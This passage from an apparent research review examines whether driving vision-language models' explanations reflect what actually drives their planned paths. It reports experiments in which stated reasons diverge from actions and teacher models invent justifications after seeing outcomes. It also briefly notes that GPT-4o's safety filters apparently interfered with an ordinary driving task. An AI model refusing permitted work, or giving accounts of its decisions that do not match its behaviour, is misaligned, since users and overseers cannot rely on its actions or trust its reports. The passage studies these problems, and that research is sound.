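| Model | Balanced accuracy (%) | All four right (%) | Omission or swap (% of failures) | Negative hallucination (% of failures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 70.4 | 25.9 | 58 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.7 | 20.9 | 56 | 65 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 64.9 | 11.4 | 69 | 58 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.3 | 10.7 | 81 | 26 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 58.5 | 6.6 | 68 | 84 |

Qwen3-VL-8B and VideoLLaMA3 had similar balanced accuracy but made opposite errors. Qwen3-VL-8B mostly failed by answering "no" too often, missing real accidents, and VideoLLaMA3 by answering "yes" too often, reporting accidents that did not occur.

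The swap is the failure most relevant to false causes, because the model accepts a wrong account of an accident that is in the video. GPT-5 mini answered "yes" to the false alternative on at least one of the two videos for only 12.9% of pairs, so swaps can account for at most 17% of its failures. Its larger problem was that its answers often did not change when the video did. When the accident disappeared, its answer to the true question changed from "yes" to "no" on only 29.1% of pairs.

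This second kind of error is closer to hallucination than to a causal error. The correct answer to "Did the lane change cause the collision?" is no for the accident-free version simply because it contains no collision. However, Zhou and colleagues report that causal and counterfactual questions were consistently among the hardest, while questions about the main road users were usually the easiest. They attribute this partly to the models' tendency to associate accident scenes with stereotypical causes.

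The comparison between models is not entirely even. The open models answered one question at a time, while GPT-5 and the Gemini models received the questions about a video in one batch, which may have helped them detect that two questions excluded each other. The generated videos seem good enough for these tests, since a simple classifier distinguished them from real footage with only 53.6% accuracy. However, they all come from one generator and may share subtler flaws.

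Zhou and colleagues also used the video pairs to improve answers. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered a question, they lowered the scores of words that the model also favoured for the matching video, and its rate of getting all four answers right rose from 10.7% to 18.6%. The method is hard to apply on the road because it needs an accident-free video of the same scene, which isn't available there.

### Consistency when the options move or the clock runs on

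A model may get a right answer in any of these tests by luck. To check for this, Chang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs*, ask each multiple-choice question four times, with the four options in a different order each time, and count an answer only if the model is right every time. Their test, FutureVQA, has about 2,700 human-written questions about driving clips. In the first part, the model sees the frame that the question is about.

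If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, it is right on a single try with probability $k + (1-k)/4$ and on all four tries with probability $k + (1-k)/256$. The single-try score therefore determines the expected four-try score.

| Model | One try (%) | All four tries (%) | Predicted for four tries (%) | 1 second ahead (%) | 12 seconds ahead (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.1 | 69.1 | 72.2 | 61.9 | 40.7 |
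| GPT-4o | 76.2 | 66.1 | 68.4 | 59.1 | 31.6 |
| LLaVA-Video | 65.4 | 58.1 | 54.0 | 53.7 | 43.4 |
| CogVLM-17B | 53.1 | 29.3 | 37.7 | 22.8 | 14.0 |

In one passage, Chang and colleagues attribute the drop between one try and four to sensitivity to the order of the options. In another, they attribute it mostly to guessing. By the calculation, guessing accounts for about three quarters of GPT-4o's drop and nearly two thirds of CogVLM's, so it is probably the main reason. The rest may well come from the order of the options.

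The last two columns show a harder task, in which the model is given five seconds of video and answers questions about a later moment it has not seen. GPT-4o scores higher than LLaVA-Video on questions about one second ahead, but much lower on questions about 12 seconds ahead. Chang and colleagues conclude that good perception does not guarantee good reasoning about how a scene develops. That is fair, but part of the decline is unavoidable because five seconds of footage cannot determine where everyone will be 12 seconds later. Without human scores on the same questions, we cannot tell how much of the decline reflects poor reasoning.

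*How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026) reports that models scored 0.07–0.25 on detecting acceleration and 0.08–0.33 on estimating direction. People's overall results were close to those of the best models, so the questions were evidently hard to answer from the material provided. GPT-4o scored 13 points below the smaller GPT-4o mini, apparently because its safety filters interfered with the task. A low score therefore does not necessarily mean that a model misunderstood the scene.

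### Which visible things matter to the vehicle

An explanation of driving also has to pick out the few visible things that affect the vehicle. CausalDriveBench tests this with the three labels described earlier: active for things that affect the vehicle now, dormant for things one step away from affecting it, and distractor for the rest. Chembu and colleagues used an LLM to write 7,285 questions from their corrected causal graphs of 815 short scenes, all from nuScenes, a dataset of city driving in Boston and Singapore. About a third of the questions concern active things, a fifth dormant ones and nearly half distractors.

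Of the questions, 83.3% are yes-or-no and 16.7% have four options, which gives a chance level of

$$0.833 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.167 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \approx 45.8\%$$

The answers appear to be reliable, even though a model drafted the graphs and reviewers edited 46% of them. In a blind check of 365 questions, independent annotators disagreed with the official answer only three times. The dormant label is less reliable. Two people who separately labelled 50 scenes agreed well on what was active (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.87) or a distractor (0.91), but less well on what was dormant (0.63).

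Chembu and colleagues tested ten driving VLAs and three general VLMs (the last three in the table). In "real cause" questions, the model chooses what is affecting the vehicle from four options. In "false cause" questions, the model judges whether a conspicuous but irrelevant thing explains the vehicle's behaviour, and the correct answer is that it does not. Two LLM judges also scored each model's reasoning from 0 to 2, both overall and for awareness of conditions, for example that a pedestrian would matter only if they stepped into the road.

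| Model | All questions (%) | Real cause (%) | False cause rejected (%) | Reasoning (0–2) | Conditions (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImpromptuVLA-7B | 69.3 | 87.5 | 58.6 | 1.06 | 0.63 |
| OpenREAD | 63.8 | 87.9 | 41.0 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| Orion | 57.3 | 0.0 | 94.1 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| UniDrive-VLA | 54.9 | 82.4 | 15.4 | 1.12 | 0.74 |
| RecogDrive | 54.3 | 87.6 | 29.1 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| SafeAuto | 49.4 | 66.8 | 40.7 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
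| WiseAD | 39.4 | 26.7 | 16.2 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 36.9 | 47.2 | 16.7 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| SimLingo | 34.0 | 51.7 | 14.3 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| OmniDrive | 24.1 | 6.3 | 23.0 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Cosmos-Reason-2 | 70.6 | 86.8 | 69.8 | 1.19 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.0 | 58.5 | 64.7 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 62.9 | 73.8 | 44.9 | 1.19 | 0.86 |

The best score was 70.6%, which a model would get if it could answer about 46% of the questions and guessed the rest. All 13 models are small, with roughly 8 billion parameters, so the results show little about what the largest current models can do.

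UniDrive-VLA chose the real cause from four options 82.4% of the time but rejected a false one only 15.4% of the time. It might give a passenger a good answer to "Why are we slowing down?" but might well answer "yes" wrongly to "Are we slowing down because of that parked lorry?" Models similarly found causal links between unrelated events in *Mr. Bean*.

Some of these errors may come from a habit of answering "yes" whatever the scene shows. SimLingo rejected only 14.3% of false causes but scored 72.5% on yes-or-no questions about whether one cause makes another less necessary. Orion rejected 94.1% of false causes but scored only 12.1% on the second kind of question. Chembu and colleagues recognise that answer habits distort the results for the second kind, but the same habits probably affect the false-cause results too.

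Four models scored below chance, which ignorance alone would not explain. One possible reason is that the scoring counts unparseable answers as wrong. Orion got 0% on every multiple-choice question, which Chembu and colleagues attribute to its output format, but it scored 68.7% on the yes-or-no questions, the fourth-best result. Its reasoning score of 0.19 shows that it gave almost no reasoning, not that it gave false reasons, because a zero on the judges' scale means that an element is missing.

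Every model's reasoning was weakest on awareness of conditions, which averaged 0.54, compared with 1.16 for consistency between reasoning and answer. The models' explanations thus tend to fit their answers fairly well but leave out when a cause would apply. The two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, ranked the models very similarly, so the result does not depend on which judge scored them.

### The cost of learning to drive

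Four of the VLAs are each closely related to one of the three general VLMs, so comparing them gives a rough measure of how training for driving affects answers about causes.

| General VLM | Driving VLA | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | OpenREAD | −2.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | RecogDrive | −8.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | UniDrive-VLA | −11.2 |
| Cosmos-Reason-2 | Alpamayo 1.5 | −33.7 |

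The pairs are not exact matches. RecogDrive builds on InternVL3, not 3.5, and Chembu and colleagues list the basis of Alpamayo 1.5 only as "Cosmos-Reason". Alpamayo's score is also below chance, so part of its 33.7-point loss may come from a change in how it answers rather than in its ability to reason. Comparing OpenREAD with UniDrive-VLA is more informative because both start from Qwen3-VL-8B. Chembu and colleagues think differences in training rewards explain the spread, but they did not retrain any model to test this.

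The benchmark shows no sign that models that understand causes better also drive better. Across the 13 models, the correlation between accuracy on the questions and error in the predicted path is −0.1. UniDrive-VLA predicted paths best, with an average error of 0.68 metres over three seconds, but came seventh on the questions. InternVL3.5-8B came fifth on the questions and twelfth on paths. With only 13 models, however, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, which rules out a close link between the two abilities but not a moderate one.

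Chembu and colleagues also asked the models for a new path under a changed premise, for example that a green light had been red. They compared the results with 1,000 reference paths, which an LLM agent had planned and software had checked for collisions. Orion's path stayed practically the same in 98.7% of cases and RecogDrive's in 89.0%. WiseAD did best, with a suitable change in 48.7%. The premise came only in words, while the camera images still showed the original scene, so the unchanged paths may not reflect a failure to connect reasoning with action. Developers may want a driving model to rely on its camera images when a text prompt contradicts them.

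## Experiments that change the scene or the explanation

Researchers can avoid a conflict between the prompt and the camera images by editing the images, for example by erasing the pedestrian given as the reason for braking in a model's explanation. If the model then brakes just as hard, the pedestrian was probably not the reason. Researchers can also leave the images unchanged and rewrite the explanation before the model plans a path, to test whether the path depends on the explanation.

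Let $I$ be the images, $s$ the other inputs, such as the vehicle's recent speed, $c$ the explanation and $a$ the action. A model that explains before it acts works in two steps:

$$c \sim p(c \mid I, s), \qquad a \sim p(a \mid c, I, s)$$

Because the images $I$ appear in both steps, they can affect the action directly or through the explanation $c$. Replacing $I$ and running the model again measures both effects together, while replacing only $c$ isolates the effect of the words.

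Neither experiment tests whether the explanation is true of the scene. Suppose a model mistakes a life-size figure on a poster for a pedestrian and brakes. Its explanation, "Braking for the pedestrian", is false, but it is faithful to the model's decision if erasing the poster makes the model drive on. Better vision would correct this explanation. Now suppose a real pedestrian steps out, and a second model brakes only because its speed record shows that the car was already slowing. If this model gives the same explanation, it fits the scene but is unfaithful to the decision, and better vision would not correct that.

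### Masking the cause of an accident

Oh and Lee masked one part of the frames before the collision in accident videos: the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object or a patch of background. They then recorded how often models and people changed their decision on whether to stop, slow down or keep their speed. People changed their decisions much more often when the cause was masked than in the other two cases. The models changed theirs almost equally often in all three.

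Each cell below gives the percentage of decisions that changed, first for a model with ordinary fine-tuning and then for one also trained to write counterfactuals before deciding.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Cause masked | Irrelevant object masked | Background masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 (1) | 45.5 → 49.4 | 46.3 → 49.8 | 47.5 → 50.8 |
| InternVL2 (2) | 40.8 → 45.1 | 36.7 → 40.4 | 38.5 → 41.6 |
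| InternVL2.5 (1) | 42.5 → 38.2 | 41.6 → 37.3 | 45.2 → 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (3) | 45.7 → 52.4 | 45.7 → 54.6 | 45.8 → 51.9 |
| VideoLLaMA2 (7) | 43.4 → 50.8 | 39.6 → 51.9 | 41.4 → 51.3 |

Including six further versions with reinforcement learning, the averages are 43.8%, 43.5% and 43.8%.

The high rate for background patches suggests that much of this is instability, which Chang and colleagues also found in driving models. A program that ignored the video and randomly chose "stop" 20% of the time, "slow down" 20% and "keep speed" 60% would change its decision in 56% of repeated trials. Running the models twice on the unedited videos would show how much of the 44% is noise, but the comparison did not include this test.

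The models were also poor at the task. The correct answer for half the test clips is to keep speed, so a program that always gave that answer would be right 50% of the time. The published scores imply accuracies of 42–53% for the ten versions in the table. The experiment is good evidence that these models did not base their decisions on the cause of the accident, but models that can barely tell when to stop had little chance of passing the test.

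### More stopping after counterfactual training

In the counterfactual training, the model learned to write a question such as "What if the pedestrian had not crossed against the signal?", answer it, and then decide. A larger VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, wrote the training texts and the reference decisions. Human reviewers checked 100 of its annotations and found major errors or invented content in 14.

After the training, all five models answered correctly more often on clips where they should stop, but less often on clips where they should keep their speed. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the share of correct answers rose from 21.7% to 45.7% on "stop" clips and fell from 59.3% to 45.1% on "keep speed" clips. Its overall accuracy barely changed, from about 44.6% to 43.2%, so the training had made the model more inclined to stop but no better at judging when to stop.

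Oh and Lee then applied reinforcement learning, which could have corrected the bias by rewarding right decisions. The 24-point gap on "stop" clips remained. When they removed a reward for stopping correctly, the gap was still 17.7 points, so that reward was not the main cause. The version with counterfactual training but no reinforcement learning stopped or slowed down in 69% of videos of ordinary driving, compared with 25% for its counterpart.

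To test whether words about hazards had simply made the model more cautious, the researchers inserted text into the input for ordinary driving videos. Hazard-related text raised the counterfactual model's rate of unnecessary stopping or slowing from 69% to 72%, but text unrelated to safety raised it to 79%, so the model was sensitive to added text in general. The researchers also estimated which parts of the image the model's words depended on, and how well those parts matched the object that caused the accident barely changed.

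A cautious bias can look like better driving. On 5,119 samples from OmniDrive, an existing dataset with counterfactual training texts, the model trained on those texts planned a sideways movement of at least 30 cm in 3.1% of cases, compared with 8.9% for the model trained without them. Among samples where the real vehicle made such a movement, the rates were 6.0% with the texts and 17.9% without. Most driving in this dataset is straight ahead, so a model that rarely moves sideways can have a low average error while missing many of the turns.

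### Erasing one object at a time

Masking an object can change a model's output simply because the mask looks odd. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced each object with realistic background generated by an image-editing model. They used this method, called CVAA, to produce 3,062 pairs of original and edited images from 210 city scenes in nuScenes. For each pair, they compared the paths planned by Alpamayo 1, an earlier version of NVIDIA's driving VLA.

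Alpamayo generates several possible paths, so the researchers averaged them. If $\bar{p}_t$ is the average position at step $t$ and $\bar{p}_t^{\,-i}$ is the same after erasing object $i$, the effect of the object over $T$ steps is

$$AD_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert \bar{p}_t^{\,-i} - \bar{p}_t \right\rVert$$

Cars had the largest effect in 37.1% of scenes, people in 22.9% and traffic lights in 19.5%. In one scene, a tennis racket had the largest effect. Traffic lights had more effect than would be expected from their small size in the image. Erasing a red light moved the path by 0.76 metres on average, compared with 0.23 metres for a green one, though the researchers could determine the colour of only 119 of 531 lights.

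The researchers ran each test three times with different random seeds, and an object's rank within its scene varied by an average of 4.7 places. Random rankings of 15 objects, roughly the average number per scene, would vary by about 7.5. The ranking therefore contains some information, but the top object in a single scene may be there by chance, so the evidence is too weak to conclude that Alpamayo relies on tennis rackets to steer. Larger objects also tended to have larger effects, perhaps partly because erasing them changes more of the image.

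The set-up was also unusual for the model, because Panda and colleagues blanked every camera except the front one and supplied a single still image, so Alpamayo could not see anything move. They measured only the path and did not compare it with the model's explanation. Their results can show that a traffic light matters to the path, but a test of faithfulness would also have to check whether the model named the light in its explanation.

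### Blank images and changed weather

A cruder experiment removes the whole image. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) asked six open VLMs yes-or-no questions, such as "Should the driver turn on the headlights?", with the driving image and with a blank one. They report strong performance without images, much as Xie and colleagues did for DriveBench. The main prompt required a yes or no, so a confident answer to a blank image partly reflects the instructions. But in a follow-up that let models give their evidence, some still recommended an action instead of stating that they had none.

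The researchers also turned 24 clear-weather scenes into fog, rain and snow while keeping everything else the same. The models changed 29.2% of their answers on average, from 13.4% for Moondream to 39.3% for PaliGemma. A higher rate is not always better, because fog should change the answer about headlights but not necessarily the answer about a nearby pedestrian. PaliGemma changed its answers most often but got 66.7% of the weather questions right, compared with 78.3% for LLaVA-OV.

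Moondream's low rate is still a bad sign. When the researchers reworded a question without changing its meaning, the model gave a different answer about 20% of the time, so wording affected it more than the weather did. It answered 80.2% of questions about night scenes correctly, but only 36.6% of those about clear days. Gangisetty and colleagues attribute this gap to the model's tendency to answer "yes" when asked about precautions, which is often the right answer at night. If such a model recommends headlights "because of the fog" on a foggy day, the fog may not have affected the recommendation.

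### Models trained without reasoning

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) make the most direct claim against explanations in *More Than Meets the Eye?*. They hypothesize that the reasoning a driving model learns to write is a by-product of training and does not produce the path, which they call the "Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis". They built a dataset of about 50,000 driving samples in which GPT-4.1 explained each expert path, then trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different parts of the data missing. "Motion and route data" below means the vehicle's current state, recent movements and navigation goal, all supplied as text.

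| What the model had | Driving score in simulation | Average path error over 3 seconds (m) | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, motion and route data, reasoning | 92.4 | 0.33 | 2.15 |
| The same without reasoning | 92.6 | 0.33 | 2.55 |
| Motion and route data only | 92.5 | 0.32 | 2.45 |
| Images and reasoning, but no record of recent movements | 87.9 | 0.78 | 5.09 |
| Images and reasoning only | 79.2 | 2.26 | 6.58 |

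The model in the third row had no view of the road but drove as well as the model in the first row. A car usually keeps moving much as it has been, so its recent motion largely predicts its next three seconds.

Song and colleagues also altered the motion data for a model trained to reason and then trained further with reinforcement learning. Adding a sideways velocity equal to 10% of the vehicle's speed shifted the end of the planned path by an average of 8.71 metres. The shift was 7.58 metres for their version of OmniDrive, a system that uses counterfactual reasoning to reduce this kind of dependence. Mirroring the record of recent movements was more telling, since a planner ought to respond somewhat to sideways movement. Both models then reversed the direction of their plans in every case. The reasoning model's text often still gave correct reasons for steering left round a visible bend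 while its path went right.

Attention, the weight a model gives to earlier tokens when it produces a new one, provided weaker evidence for the same conclusion. As the model generated a path, its final layer gave 27.0% of its attention to the motion and route data, 19.4% to the reasoning and 1.8% to the images. The reasoning's share is not negligible, and attention alone does not establish that a token changed the output.

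In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, a separate study from DashBench, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) point out a gap in the training comparison. It shows that a model trained without reasoning can plan well, but not that another model ignores the reasoning it has written. That model may still use its reasoning even if it could plan well without it.

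Chahe and Zhou (2025) obtained a result more favourable to reasoning. They fine-tuned several small VLMs on driving questions, and the models trained on GPT-4o's reasoning chains consistently outperformed those trained only on the answers. The two findings may be compatible, because recent motion predicts a short path very well but is probably less useful for predicting a decision that depends on what other road users are doing.

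### Rewriting the model's own reasoning

Manalu and colleagues edited the text that trained driving models had written about a scene before planning a path. They deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, inserted a decision from another scene, negated the decision using a fixed template, or had a language model rewrite the decision, for example from "nudge left" around a truck to "nudge right".

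Any change of wording can move the path a little, even if the meaning stays the same. The researchers therefore subtracted the effect of a paraphrase $c_{\text{para}}$. If $D$ is the average distance between two paths, the effect of an edit that turns $c$ into $c'$ is

$$\Delta = D\big(a(c'),\, a(c)\big) - D\big(a(c_{\text{para}}),\, a(c)\big)$$

For comparison, they also blanked the cameras, which moved the path by 2.4–3.3 metres on average. The table gives each edit's effect as a percentage of that shift. DriveLM has 799 city scenes, and PhysicalAI-AV has 349 real driving events.

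| Model and test set | Deleted | Filler | Other scene's decision | Decision rewritten | Decision negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19 | 17 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7 | 8 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26 | 17 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 3 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0 | 3 | 14 | 19 | 18 |

AutoVLA and ORION depended more on the presence of normal text than on its meaning. Alpamayo 1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Deleting its reasoning changed the path no more than paraphrasing it did, but all three changes of meaning changed the path considerably. The model apparently does not need its reasoning to plan a path, but a wrong decision in the text can still alter that path.

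This contradicts the decoupling hypothesis, at least for Alpamayo 1.5. Its training may explain the difference. According to Manalu and colleagues, the released Alpamayo-R1 was trained only by imitation, while Alpamayo 1.5, which has the same architecture, was also trained with reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's published method for this stage rewards agreement between reasoning and action. Song and colleagues' reinforcement learning rewarded accurate paths and the right format, so it did less to train their model to follow its own text.

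Manalu and colleagues describe the coupling as weak because even the strongest edit had less than a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a demanding standard, because rewriting Alpamayo 1.5's decision still moved the end of its path by 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, which could determine whether a car passes a parked truck or hits it. But the measure records only distance, so it does not show whether the path moved in the direction that would match the new text.

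To check direction, the researchers looked at unedited outputs in which the model's text predicted a move to the left or right. AutoVLA's path ended on the predicted side in 187 of 202 cases on DriveLM and 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo-R1's did so in 59 of 121 cases and Alpamayo 1.5's in 71 of 155, no better than chance. So the model whose path depended most on the content of its text also matched the predicted direction least often, while AutoVLA's path usually matched its text without depending much on it.

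Part of this contrast may come from the kinds of movement described in the models' outputs. AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths on DriveLM ended a median of seven metres apart, as expected for turns at junctions. Alpamayo's published examples are small nudges round obstacles. On a road that bends left, a vehicle can nudge right within its lane and still end up to the left of its original heading. A fairer check would measure the path relative to the lane.

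Manalu and colleagues also changed the scene by erasing the object that each model had named as its reason. This gave 157 cases for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. The new explanations never cited the erased object as still present or relevant, which is better than the masking results might suggest. But the planned path did not always match the new explanation. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's original explanation described a nudge to the right around a stopped truck. After the truck was erased, the new explanation described a nudge to the left for another vehicle, but the planned path was nearly the same.

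### Agreement is not enough

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish "functional" reasoning, which improves driving, from faithful reasoning. An annotator compared explanations from before and after reinforcement learning in 200 samples from Alpamayo. The sideways accuracy of the model's path improved most reliably where the explanation had also improved, but the path often got better even where the explanation stayed much the same or got worse.

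They define the strictest form of faithfulness as a chain in which each step depends only on the one before. With $o$ for the observation, $z_1$ for the description of the scene, $z_2$ for the justification, $z_3$ for the chosen manoeuvre and $a$ for the path, it is

$$p(a, z_1, z_2, z_3 \mid o) = p(z_1 \mid o)\,p(z_2 \mid z_1)\,p(z_3 \mid z_2)\,p(a \mid z_3)$$

This requirement is probably too strict for driving. "Turn right" does not specify the curve of the kerb, so a good planner also has to use the images directly. A weaker requirement would be that the stated reason affects the path, even if other inputs affect it too.

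Because interventions require a lot of resources, the researchers trained a model called Pinocchio to check agreement between steps, including whether the description fits the scene and whether the path fits the justification, and used the results as a reward. On about 20,000 German driving scenes, the share of outputs that passed all five checks was 27.7% after imitation training, 43.4% after reinforcement learning for path accuracy alone, and 61.4% with Pinocchio's reward added. The average path error was slightly higher with Pinocchio's reward (4.32 metres) than with the accuracy reward alone (4.17 metres). Gemini 3.1 Pro both labelled Pinocchio's training data and graded the results, so part of the gain may reflect criteria specific to Gemini.

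Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass every check and still compute its path without using the text. Their score also mixes an explanation's truth with its faithfulness to the model's decision. The model that braked for a poster would therefore fail the check on its scene description, even though its explanation reflected its decision exactly.

Foutter and colleagues also inserted hazards such as fires, falling cyclists and oncoming vehicles into 66 scenes. The Pinocchio-trained model's reasoning responded appropriately in 18.2% of scenes and its path in 31.8%. In 7.6%, both responded appropriately and the path followed from the reasoning. Foutter and colleagues call this 1.6 times the rate of Alpamayo 1.5, but the difference is five scenes against three. If the Pinocchio model's two responses were independent, they would still coincide in about four scenes. The stronger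 finding is that every tested model missed most of the hazards. It is evidently much easier for the models to leave out an erased object than to notice an added one.

### Reasons supplied by people

*CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) puts human reasons into the prompt, whereas in the experiments above the reasons came from the model. In its scenario, adapted from a real drive with Tesla's driver-assistance software, an automated vehicle is behind a cyclist on a narrow two-way road with double solid yellow lines. The VLM has to choose between overtaking and staying behind, which sets safety and legality against comfort and efficiency.

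The researchers compared the model's decisions with and without the explicit reasons. They then varied the time until an oncoming vehicle would arrive, whether another vehicle was waiting behind, and how long the vehicle had followed the cyclist. Including the reasons significantly changed the model's decisions and brought them closer to experts' recommendations. But the model responded unevenly to the changing conditions, so it did not weigh every kind of reason appropriately.

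This does not necessarily contradict Chembu and colleagues' finding that a changed premise often had little effect on the planned path, because following a reason in the instructions is a different ability from acting on one's own explanation. The VLM here chose between two options in words, whereas a driving VLA has to turn a premise into a path. The design may also have favoured a positive result, because Suryana and colleagues first selected the model and prompting method whose decisions agreed best with the experts when the prompt included the reasons. Their result shows that reasons in the prompt can influence a well-chosen VLM, but it does not show how faithful the VLM's own explanations are.

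### Objections to the experiments

If a path changes after an edit, the model may be reacting to a flaw in the edited image. Realistic editing reduces this risk. Manalu and colleagues' five raters gave the chosen editing method 4.45 out of 5 for realism when they saw only the edited image. The researchers also discarded images with visible traces, such as the red glow of an erased car's tail lights. A model might still detect flaws that people miss. The best safeguard is to erase something irrelevant of similar size in the same scene and compare the effects. Oh and Lee's irrelevant and background masks roughly do this.

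A planned path that stays the same after an object is erased is also ambiguous. Manalu and colleagues erased objects from the images but kept the record of the vehicle's motion. If the human driver had already begun to brake for a pedestrian, the input still showed the vehicle slowing after the pedestrian was erased. The pedestrian would then have influenced the plan indirectly, through the driver's reaction, and the explanation "braking for the pedestrian" would be incomplete but not false. Similarly, when two objects are each enough to make the vehicle stop, such as a red light and a stationary car, erasing only one may not change the path, so researchers need to erase both to detect their effect.

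Most of the models in these experiments are small. Oh and Lee's have up to 7 billion parameters, those of Gangisetty and colleagues up to 8 billion, and Alpamayo 1.5 has 10 billion. Larger models may well be more stable and detect more. But even within this range, size did not always help, since the shift towards stopping was greatest in Oh and Lee's two largest models. Small models may be fairly representative of driving systems, which must respond quickly on a vehicle's own hardware. The results are a weaker guide to large commercial VLMs that explain recorded video.

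Finally, an explanation is not unfaithful just because it omits a factor that affects the path. "Slowing for the car ahead" is consistent with speed, road surface or a distant traffic light also playing a part, and no usable explanation could list every factor. Manalu and colleagues also cite warnings against judging faithfulness by such an omission alone. If Alpamayo's path shifts when someone erases a tennis racket, its explanation about the car ahead may be incomplete, but showing that it is unfaithful would require erasing the car.

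## Training data and methods as a source of wrong causes and as a remedy

Researchers suspect that four features of training and input lead models to give false causes. Models learn which words usually go together, and they may receive too few frames to tell what happened first. They also learn from reasons written by someone who knew the outcome, and some are rewarded for planning a good path regardless of the reason they give. Controlled experiments show that knowing the outcome makes written reasons worse, and that path rewards can leave poor reasons almost unchanged. The roles of word patterns and missing frames are closer to conjecture.

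### Word patterns and missing frames

Suppose a driver slows for a junction in the rain, and a model has produced the words "The car slowed because of the". If the model weighed its evidence perfectly, Bayes' rule would give the odds of the next word:

$$\frac{p(\text{rain}\mid\text{video, words})}{p(\text{junction}\mid\text{video, words})}=\frac{p(\text{rain}\mid\text{words})}{p(\text{junction}\mid\text{words})}\times\frac{p(\text{video}\mid\text{rain, words})}{p(\text{video}\mid\text{junction, words})}$$

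The first factor on the right comes from text and the second from the video. In an invented example, "rain" follows these words four times as often as "junction", while a blurred video favours "junction" by only two to one. The model would then rate "rain" twice as likely as "junction". A clear video that favoured "junction" by twenty to one would instead make "junction" five times as likely as "rain". Relying on word patterns is reasonable on average, because rain often is the reason, but it produces false causes in clips that depart from the pattern.

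Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *AnchorReasoning* that models may rely on language in this way if the reasons in their training data are not linked to regions of the image. They assume this rather than test it. The indirect evidence is fairly good, since some models answer driving questions about as well with a black image as with a real one. But that shows only that some models rely on language. Tracing a false cause to this reliance would require comparing two versions of a model that differ only in how often their training text pairs rain with slowing.

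Missing frames can hide the order of events. At two frames per second, two cars that brake 0.3 seconds apart have a 40% chance (1 − 0.3/0.5) of first showing their brake lights in the same frame. The model then has to guess which braked first, and it may well base that guess on word patterns.

Bao and colleagues trained eight models on single images, each combining the views from three front cameras, with the vehicle's recent motion given as text. When a trained model had located an important road user, it named the type correctly 90–98% of the time. Seven of the eight scored only 0.45–0.48 out of 1 on what the road user was doing, such as slowing or turning. The researchers attribute these low scores to the lack of earlier frames. This is plausible, but the eighth model, Alpamayo 1.5, scored 0.71 with the same kind of input, so the missing frames cannot be the whole explanation. In DashBench,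 drawing all the frames from the incident raised GPT-5's score by only about four points, although that experiment changed the input and not the training.

Labels can also be wrong when they are written from too few frames. *MCAM* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows an example from the driving dataset CoVLA in which a language model wrote the reference text from particular frames and got the vehicle's direction wrong. A model trained on such labels may learn the error even if its own input contains enough frames to avoid it.

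### Reasons written with the outcome known

Developers often have a large "teacher" VLM write the reasons that a driving model learns from, and they commonly give the teacher the path that the vehicle later took. The teacher can then work backwards from that path to a reason that fits it.

*Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* reports a direct test. The researchers chose 100 scenes in which the vehicle stopped (55), braked hard (30) or turned sharply (15). The teacher model, Qwen3.5-397B, generated two explanations of each scene from the same 12 images, the same data on the vehicle's motion and route, and the same instructions, at a setting that removes random variation in wording. The prompts differed only in that one also contained ten points along the path the vehicle actually took over the next five seconds. Neither prompt included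 an instruction to justify a known action.

Two annotators then rated all 200 explanations without knowing the hypothesis, which prompt had produced each one, or where the vehicle went. They also compared the two explanations of each scene side by side.

| Measure | Future path hidden | Future path shown |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations with a severe hallucination | 29.0% | 50.0% |
| Judged the better of the pair | 60.5% | 24.0% |

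The remaining 15.5% of comparisons were ties. A severe hallucination here is an invented object, event, traffic control or interaction that matters to the explanation. In one case, the vehicle had turned, and the teacher invented a compulsory-turn sign that would have explained why.

With 100 scenes, a 21-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The explanations written with the path in view also scored lower for support from the scene, specific detail and coherence. Despite its name, the combined "causal faithfulness" score rates how well the reason fits the scene, not whether it reflects how the teacher reached its decision.

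The effect is probably smaller in ordinary driving, because the researchers found that the damage was concentrated in scenes where the cause was hard to identify. They also tested only one teacher, with its extended reasoning switched off. Even without hindsight, 29% of the explanations contained a severe hallucination, so hindsight is not the only problem.

### Deciding before seeing the path

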